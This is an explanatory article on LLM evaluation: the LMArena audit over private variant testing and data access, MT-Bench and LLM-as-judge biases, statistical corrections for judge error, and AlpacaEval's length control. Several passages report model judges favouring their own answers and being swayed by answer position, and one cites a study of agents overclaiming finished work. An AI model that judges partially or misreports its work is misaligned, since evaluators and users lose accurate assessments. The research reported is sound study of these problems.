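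LMArena objected that the first version of the audit left out the confidence intervals, which overlap. The revised version includes them. Each identical copy's score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 15, so a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena said.

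But noise alone lets a provider benefit from entering the same model twice, if it can withdraw the copy that scored 1052 and publish the one that scored 1069. With a standard error of 11, the better of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points above the model's true strength.

The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is harder to explain by chance. The same calculation gives a probability of about 3% that a gap that large would arise by chance. But the auditors describe these scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so 3% is probably too low.

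### How much the best of many gains

The more versions a provider tests, the higher the best score tends to be. Suppose the measured scores of N versions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, their spread. The expected best score is then

mean + c × s

where c depends only on N.

| Versions tested | c | Gain with a spread of 5 points | Gain with a spread of 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
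| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of versions but in direct proportion to the spread. Going from 10 versions to 50 increases the gain by less than half.

LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a spread of about 5. The auditors' revised simulation gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 model versions, which implies a spread of about 27. A summary in the same draft of the paper still gives about 100 points for only 10 model versions, which implies a spread of 65. The two figures in the paper cannot come from the same simulation, because testing more model versions never lowers the expected best score. The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first draft, whose simulation LMArena had criticized. The abstract that the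 conference NeurIPS published later in 2025 gives no figure for the gain.

The Decoder nevertheless repeated the claim that a model could gain around 100 points from ten entries, even when the versions differed only minimally. With such small differences, the gain would be closer to 8 points.

A spread of about 5 points is what chance alone would produce. If a model receives n votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, the standard error of its Arena score is

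347 / √n

With 3,000 votes this is 6.3 points, so the expected gain for the best of 50 identical models is about 14 points. If a quarter of the votes are ties, which vary less than wins and losses, the gain drops to about 12. The two sides hardly disagree about identical models. The auditors calculated 17.7 points for the same case in an appendix, but they used an approximation, √(2 ln N), that gives 2.80 instead of 2.25 for 50 versions.

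Their real disagreement is about versions that differ. The auditors assume that they usually do, because a company ends up with several candidates trained on different data or with different settings. The spread of the measured scores then has two sources:

s² = (real spread)² + (noise)²

If the total spread is 27 points and the noise is 5, real differences between versions account for 97% of the variance (704 of 729). The best of 50 versions is expected to score 61 points above average, and about 59 of those points would remain however many people voted afterward.

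### Is a real advantage a problem?

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena complained that the auditors' simulation mixed up these two effects. It argued that choosing the best version is acceptable, because benchmarks are partly meant to help people do that, and that the noise disappears as new visitors vote.

The second half of this is correct, but the boost takes time to fade. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the data, a boost of 11 points is still about 5.5 after another 3,000 votes, and it takes 27,000 more to bring it down to about 1. The Arena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so its first public score could rest entirely on the votes that had led the company to choose it. A company is also most likely to advertise that first score. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 11 points was more than the gap between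 first and second place.

The argument about real differences is also partly right. When a company releases the version that voters liked best, its users get a model that people prefer, and its higher score is accurate. But the ranking no longer compares the companies' models on equal terms. Suppose company A's versions average 1200 points with a spread of 27, company B's average 1230, and noise is negligible. If A tests 27 versions and B submits a typical one, A can expect to score about 1254 and rank above B, although most of A's versions are weaker. If B also tested 27, it would rank above A again. The auditors simulated a similar case and got the same result.

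A company can gain Arena votes with longer and more enthusiastic answers, not only better ones, as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick showed. Repeated testing therefore selects for whatever the voters happen to like, which may differ from what typical users like. This weakens the argument that testing many versions is just another way of working harder on a model. Collecting fresh votes from the same kind of people cannot correct the problem. Machine learning researchers normally choose between versions on one set of data and report results on another to avoid this kind of overfitting.

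The Arena took a more favourable view, writing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if private testing and data help models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

Nobody outside the companies and the Arena knows how much the private versions really differed, because their scores are unpublished. The 38 points between Cohere's two candidates and the large difference in rank between Meta's two versions of Maverick suggest that real differences of tens of points are possible. Two pairs are too few to show what is typical, and Meta had tuned one of its versions for conversation.

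The auditors also point to how quickly the top of the leaderboard changed. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on November 14, 2024. A new GPT-4o from OpenAI replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Google is unlikely to have developed the second model in a week, so it was probably testing several in parallel.

### Who receives the data

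A company that runs its own model can record every prompt that the Arena sends to it. The auditors estimated from the number of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit labs such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. Providers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask the Arena for a sample of up to 20%.

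Some models also appeared much more often than others. OpenAI's highest daily rate was on February 28, 2025, when GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 battles that the auditors collected. Google's was similar, with an unreleased model code-named "enigma" in 52 of 152 battles. The only model they found from Reka, a small company, peaked at 5 of 151. The daily samples were small, and comparing the highest daily rates favours companies with many models, but a rate of a third is far too high to be an accident.

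LMArena did not deny this. It said that its stated policy is to show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Collecting more votes on the leading models also makes statistical sense, since they are the hardest to tell apart. But the policy also gave new models extra weight, and every private variant counted as a new model. A company could therefore get more data by submitting more variants, which left fewer battles for older public models.

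The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models, those that people can download. LMArena objected that the audit put this share at 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The gap came mostly from different definitions. In the revised audit, models under fully open-source licences have 8.9% of the data, and models such as Llama, which people can download under more restrictive terms, have another 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure.

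### Does training on Arena data help?

To estimate the value of Arena data, the auditors trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three received the same amount of training, but the share of examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The auditors compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on the exam questions in MMLU.

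| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate increased by 112%. The auditors consider this a conservative estimate because they made little effort to optimize the training and large companies have much more data.

LMArena reasonably objected that the experiment can't show that a model would gain as much on the live site, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with a model judge and no human votes. The auditors cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the Arena's ranking in defense of their choice, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained for one will improve equally on the other. If the gain did carry over in full, it would be worth about 200 Arena points, which seems implausible for companies whose models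 already follow instructions well.

The experiment shows that training on examples from the Arena helps a model a lot with the kind of prompt that Arena visitors write. The auditors also conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains were specific to the Arena, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a little training on conversations would hardly change, so the experiment leaves open whether the Arena data also made the model more helpful to people elsewhere.

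Memorizing individual prompts probably explains little of this. The auditors examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere had received through the Arena. About 20% of the prompts in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates, but only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Learning what people tend to ask and what kinds of answers they like probably matters more.

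### Models that stopped appearing

The auditors also claim that the Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 models, while its public code listed only 47 as retired. They counted a model as retired if it averaged ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025.

The figure of 205 seems to include models that the Arena had officially retired. According to the audit, 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones were inactive, whether officially or silently retired, which adds up to 205. But about 30% of the proprietary models and a few of the open ones were on the official list of retired models. That leaves roughly 167 silent retirements, still more than two thirds of all models, including about half of the proprietary models and 87% of the open ones.

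A retired model stays in the ranking, but its score is based on old battles. This is a problem because the prompts people send change over time. In the auditors' data, prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early would have been tested on few Russian prompts.

Retiring one model can also distort the scores of others. The auditors simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the first 1,000 battles used the first kind of task, and most of the next 1,000 used the second. When D stayed to the end, its later wins corrected the early results. Retiring D halfway completely changed the final order of the four models, because B's score still reflected its early wins and B no longer faced D on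 the tasks where D was better.

In another simulation, the auditors restricted which of seven models could be compared with each other, and the ranking put several in the wrong order. Both simulations show how rankings can go wrong, but the auditors chose the numbers and did not show that the Arena's real comparisons had split into separate groups. The size of the distortion on the real leaderboard is unknown. LMArena did not contest the claim about retirements and promised to mark retired models clearly.

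### What the Arena changed

Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated all four findings in their slides when they presented the audit at NeurIPS. They had also made five recommendations, and by late 2026 the Arena had fully adopted only one, a public list of retired models, which LMArena says it has kept since June 15, 2025. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's current published rules.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
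|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Not adopted: the provider gets the results privately and Arena removes the model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per provider | Not adopted: providers may test multiple versions, within the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than others |
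| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted: public models typically have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, also reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% can still include an unreleased model.

The Arena made two further changes that it had announced in its reply. It now states explicitly in its policy that all providers may test multiple versions. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It had originally planned to do this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, so the current rule is broader.

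The preliminary label is a good remedy for the part of the gain that comes from luck, but it does nothing about the part that comes from real differences between versions, which is probably larger when a company tests many distinct candidates. Publishing the number of versions tested would at least let readers take this into account. Currently, they cannot tell from a model's score whether the model was the only version its developer tried or the best of 27.

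## MT-Bench: a language model as the judge

Collecting the thousands of votes needed for an Arena score is too slow for a developer who wants to test a new version every day, so the Arena's creators also tried using a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and tested how often GPT-4's verdicts on the answers matched people's.

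### The questions and the judge's instructions

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

The judge can rate a single answer or make a pairwise comparison. To rate an answer, it writes a short explanation and then gives a score from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average rating of its 160 answers. To compare two answers, the judge explains its verdict and then chooses answer A, answer B or a tie. Both prompts list six factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) without weights. The comparison prompt also includes an instruction to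 ignore the answers' order and length.

At first the researchers put the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4 sometimes confused one model's earlier answer with the other's. Showing it both full conversations in one prompt greatly reduced these errors.

In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added the MT-Bench score to the leaderboard, next to the Arena rating and MMLU. MT-Bench and MMLU measure different things. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small amount of good data can teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers without teaching it much else, and recommended using both kinds of test.

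MT-Bench is now so easy that it no longer separates good models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten models' answers an average rating of 9.58 out of 10.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

To check the judge, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first turn:

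| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

Excluding ties raises agreement for two reasons. With two possible verdicts instead of three, chance agreement is higher. The exclusion also removes the hardest cases. The first-turn figures imply that in 1,343 comparisons, GPT-4 and the person picked the same winner about 730 times and opposite winners about 130 times. Both called a tie about 155 times, and only one of them did about 330 times. Those 330 cases count as disagreements in the first column and vanish from the second:

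(730 + 155) / 1,343 ≈ 66%

730 / (730 + 130) ≈ 85%

GPT-4's "ties" include every case in which its verdict changed when the answers were swapped. The 85% figure therefore leaves out many of the cases in which GPT-4 was unreliable.

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge that usually sides with the majority has this advantage.

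Excluding ties, agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which scored 2.61 on MT-Bench, to GPT-4, which scored 8.99, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of one model would probably see agreement closer to 70%.

When people disagreed with GPT-4's judgment, the researchers showed them its explanation. These people called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people when the judgment is wrong.

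### Tests for bias

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then had judges compare the two answers in both orders. To test for length bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items, and put the rephrased items before the originals. This made each list twice as long without adding information.

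| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |

The position test was deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same model, which may be equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency on the hard test from 65.0% to 77.5%, but did not noticeably improve its agreement with people.

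Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as the judge. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models had a self-preference bias.

The last weakness was in grading mathematics. In one example, someone buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 could work out the total of $280 when asked directly, but as a judge it accepted an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic mistake that agreed with it. On ten such questions, judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate request, then giving it that solution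 as a reference, reduced it to 3.

### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Here is an invented example with models X and Y:

| Prompt | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X wins |
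| 2 | X | Y | Tie |
| 3 | X | Y | Tie |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y wins |
| 5 | X | Tie | Tie |

X would get 80% of the points if it always came first, and 30% if Y always came first, counting the tie as half. The combined result is 50%.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. It also produces ties both when the answers are equally good and when the judge can't compare them reliably. Large evaluations can instead show each pair once in a random order, so that the position bias roughly averages out.

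### How consistent current judges are

The 2023 judges are obsolete, and newer ones are much harder to fool with padding or bad arithmetic, but they still don't always give the same verdict twice. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9%, with the flips concentrated in about an eighth of the comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Rounding differences on busy servers may be the cause, but the study did not test this.

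These flips mostly averaged out in Gemini's ranking, where the group of top models was the same in all ten runs, whatever the group's size. The Sonnet judges were less stable, and about half of their pairs of runs put different models in the top three or top five. Even for Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be significant. The limited number of prompts caused most of that uncertainty, so a perfectly consistent judge would have had the same problem.

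Consistency also depends on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each, deciding whether AI agents had admitted leaving work unfinished. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI judges on 29 varied tasks and found that, on average, it took a majority vote of 11 verdicts to match the result of 50 with 95% probability.

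Some judges also still have a strong position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. They measured position bias as how far a given position's share of wins was from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. It was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, meaning one position won 62.5% of the time, yet this judge's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

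Judging in both orders is still necessary, because a judge with little position bias on one task can have a lot on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in that study, which used MT-Bench. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs for which Haiku's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such order-dependent pairs. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question asked, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro did so for 54% to 79%.

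Norman and colleagues also report that length bias has almost disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is puzzling because if longer answers tend to be somewhat better, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. AlpacaEval has a separate correction for length.

### Favouring related models

The evidence for self-preference is now stronger than in 2023. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge ranked its own answer to a medical question with how other judges ranked the same answer, which holds the quality of the answer fixed. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Removing the rubric made no difference to the bias.

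It is less clear whether judges also favour other models from their own developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes this bias from self-preference and from real differences in the quality of the answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it found that judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made a similar adjustment using human scores and found no significant effect in three other families.

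Changing the judge can change a ranking a lot. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were about 2 points. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini and the Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on the same benchmark. Some answers were cut off at a length limit, which may have affected this result.

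### Verdicts that form a cycle

A judge can also prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard compare every model with one baseline, so their ranking of these three would depend on which one was the baseline. A would rank first if the baseline were B, which beats C but loses to A, and last if it were C, which beats A but loses to B.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such inconsistencies are just noise. They had seven open models choose repeatedly between jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. If a model's choices come from a single ranking plus noise, and it prefers A to B and B to C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when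 the researchers kept the prompt and the order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. None of the items were chatbot answers, so the study doesn't show how common cycles are in benchmarks, but it suggests that repeating the same comparisons won't always remove them.

### Agreement on easy and hard material

Language-model judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench has not improved since 2023. The best of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges matched the human verdict in about 85% of cases without ties, the same as GPT-4 in the original study. Two people agree only 81% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement.

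Norman and colleagues stress that Cohen's kappa was at most 0.51, far lower than the 85% agreement. This comparison exaggerates the effect of correcting for chance, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two raters choose each side equally often. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which their kappa apparently includes and the 85% leaves out.

Judges differ much more on hard questions. *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of paired answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. A judge based on GPT-4o got 56.57% right in that paper, little better than guessing. In the 2026 study, which used a different procedure, GPT-4o scored 66.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge whose choices match people's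 preferences may still be unable to tell which answer is correct.

### What a verdict costs

If a comparison takes 1,500 tokens of input for the question, both answers and the instructions, that input costs about $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini and $0.0075 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues give. Judging the answers in both orders doubles the cost. Output is extra, which matters if the judge reasons at length. Zheng and colleagues paid people $20 to judge 20 two-turn questions, or $0.50 per vote. Counting only input, judging in both orders would be about 33 times cheaper with Opus and more than 1,000 times cheaper with GPT-4o mini.

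### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge accepts or rejects single answers, its pass rate is usually wrong even with unlimited data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true pass rate, a the share of bad answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and r the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. The observed pass rate is then

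p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose the judge accepts 30% of bad answers, rejects 10% of good ones, and passes 600 of 1,000 answers. The true pass rate is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. With 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, the judge accepts 450 of the good and 150 of the bad, which makes 600.

The errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A second model with a true pass rate of 60% would have an observed rate of 66%, so a real gap of 10 points would look like 6. Dividing the observed gap by 0.60 restores the real gap but enlarges the random error by the same factor.

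In practice a and r are uncertain too, because researchers have to estimate them from answers that people have also labelled. With n answers in the test, and m₀ bad and m₁ good answers in the labelled sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − a − r)²

For the example, with 100 labelled answers of each kind, the intervals are:

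| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 50% | 44.9% to 55.1% |
| Corrected, error rates from 200 human labels | 50% | 39.7% to 60.3% |
| No judge, 200 human labels from the test itself | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% |

The raw interval is the narrowest but doesn't contain the true value. The corrected interval is valid but wider than the one from human labels alone, so this judge is not worth using. Having it judge more answers would hardly help, since the margin would still be about 9 points even with an unlimited number.

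If the true pass rate is 50% and the judge's two error rates are equal, using the judge saves human labels only when those rates are below about 15%. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough to save labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval data, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

Some narrower tasks suit the method well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Against expert labels on 164 pairs, the model missed 12.9% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The paper used these error rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same across all of those pairs.

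That assumption is riskier in comparisons between models. Suppose model A has a true pass rate of 60% and model B 50%, but B's mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge accepts 50% of them, compared with 30% of A's. The observed rates are 66% for A and 70% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 67%. The correction increases B's apparent lead from 4 points to 7, although B is really 10 points worse.

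Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The quantity 1 − a − r is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the same judge, it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity separately for each model and distrusting the correction when the quantity is small.

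Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, this was more stable with weak judges. However, it needs labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if good answers are more common in the labelled sample than in the test.

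### Giving better judges more weight

Several judges can be better than one, but only if a poor judge doesn't count as much as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

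where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' strengths. If the difference in strength is 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks the stronger model 88% of the time, one with γ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with γ = 0.05 is nearly guessing. A program estimates the strengths and the values of γ together from the verdicts, without human labels. In simulations, the ordinary model became more confidently wrong as data accumulated. Its intervals kept shrinking around biased scores.

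When ten models judged early Chatbot Arena conversations, the weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched the human ranking at the time, but GPT-4's estimated lead over Claude v1 was only 0.003 and far from significant. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference ranking came from the same weighted method, which gave weighting an advantage.

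The main weakness is that γ measures how well a judge's verdicts fit the common ranking, not how often they are right. If most judges favour long answers, a judge that ignores length may get a low weight. Xu and colleagues assume the judges' errors are independent and leave shared biases to future work. They also give each judge a single γ, although a judge may evaluate code well and poetry poorly.

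### Predicting an Arena score

Kargi and Salinas use a model judge to predict the Arena score a new model would get from human voters. Their data cover 55 models, and each of eight open judges compared about 25,000 pairs of answers. A judge sees each pair in both orders and scores both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and s is the average difference between the two answers' scores.

The usual method then turns each comparison into a win, a loss or a tie. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but exaggerated the differences between them, with an average error of 45.9 Arena points. A narrow win of 9 to 8 counted as much as a win of 8 to 2, although people disagree with the judge much more often about narrow wins.

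Kargi and Salinas instead convert the difference into a probability,

1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

and fit the Bradley-Terry model to that. They choose β so that the probabilities match human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a difference of 1 point counts as a 62% win and a difference of 6 points as a 95% win. This cut the average error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order.

They then use conformal prediction, which bases the interval for a new model on the errors for earlier ones. For each model that already has a human score, they divide the size of the error by the standard error of the judge-based score. With 27 of these models, q for a 90% interval is the 26th smallest ratio. The interval for a new model is its judge-based score plus or minus q standard errors. If q is 4 and the standard error is 10, the interval extends 40 points each way.

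For models set aside for testing, the intervals contained the human score 92% to 96% of the time. Depending on the judge, they were typically 132 to 261 points wide when calculated from wins and losses, and 74 to 143 when calculated from probabilities. A developer could use the narrower intervals to estimate where a model would rank, but not to order the Arena's leaders, whose scores are much closer together.

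The 90% guarantee holds only if the judge makes similar errors on the new model as on the earlier ones. A developer who trains a model to score well with the judge would break that assumption, and nobody could tell from the interval.

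## AlpacaEval: correcting for the length of answers

Stanford researchers released AlpacaEval in May 2023, a month before MT-Bench. It has 805 instructions from five earlier collections, most of them simple requests, such as how US states got their names. For each instruction, a model judge compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer from one baseline model, in random order. In the current version, the judge's output is a probability pₓ that the tested model's answer to instruction x is better. The result is the average:

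Win rate = 100 × (1/805) Σ pₓ

The first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which soon became too easy to beat. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against it. In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 made a version of GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. The baseline's own score is 50% by definition.

### Three minutes and less than $10

Developers adopted AlpacaEval largely because it was convenient. According to its documentation, a run takes less than three minutes and costs less than $10. To check the first version's judge, the researchers collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 comparisons and measured how often a single verdict matched the majority of three people.

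| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Chose the longer answer | Cost of 1,000 verdicts | Time for 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 68% | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| One person | 65.7% | 64% | $300 | 10 hours |
| Rule: the longer answer wins | 62.2% | 100% | $0 | none |

GPT-4 did slightly better than a person, as it did on MT-Bench. The last row is more worrying, because a rule that ignores the content of the answers scored 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 19 for GPT-4. But the rule is poor at ranking models. On nine models, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's.

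The researchers did not correct for length at first, since people also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models wordy.

### The same model, brief and verbose

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model could gain by writing longer answers. They told several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

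Instructing a model to be verbose could also change the rankings. With ordinary prompts, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 15.8%. When told to be verbose, Claude 2.1 scored 24.4%.

### Predicting the result at equal length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term each for the model, the length difference and the instruction. The probability that the tested model wins is

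P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φ tanh(d/s) + ψγₓ))

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The weight φ describes how much length helps this model. The function tanh keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so the first thousand extra characters count for more than the next thousand. γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ describes how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

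To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets d to zero, which removes the middle term, and averages the predictions:

Corrected win rate = 100 × (1/805) Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ψγₓ))

Here is an invented example that leaves out the instruction term. Half of a model's answers are 1,250 characters longer than the baseline's, and it wins 60% of those comparisons. The other half are 250 characters longer, and it wins 50%. Its raw win rate is 55%. The standard deviation of the differences is 500, so d/s is 2.5 or 0.5, and tanh(d/s) is 0.987 or 0.462. Win rates of 60% and 50% correspond to exponents of 0.405 and 0:

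θ + 0.987φ = 0.405

θ + 0.462φ = 0

The solution is φ ≈ 0.77 and θ ≈ −0.36. With no difference in length, the predicted win rate is 1/(1 + e^0.36), or about 41%. The model beats the baseline on raw wins but would lose to it at equal length.

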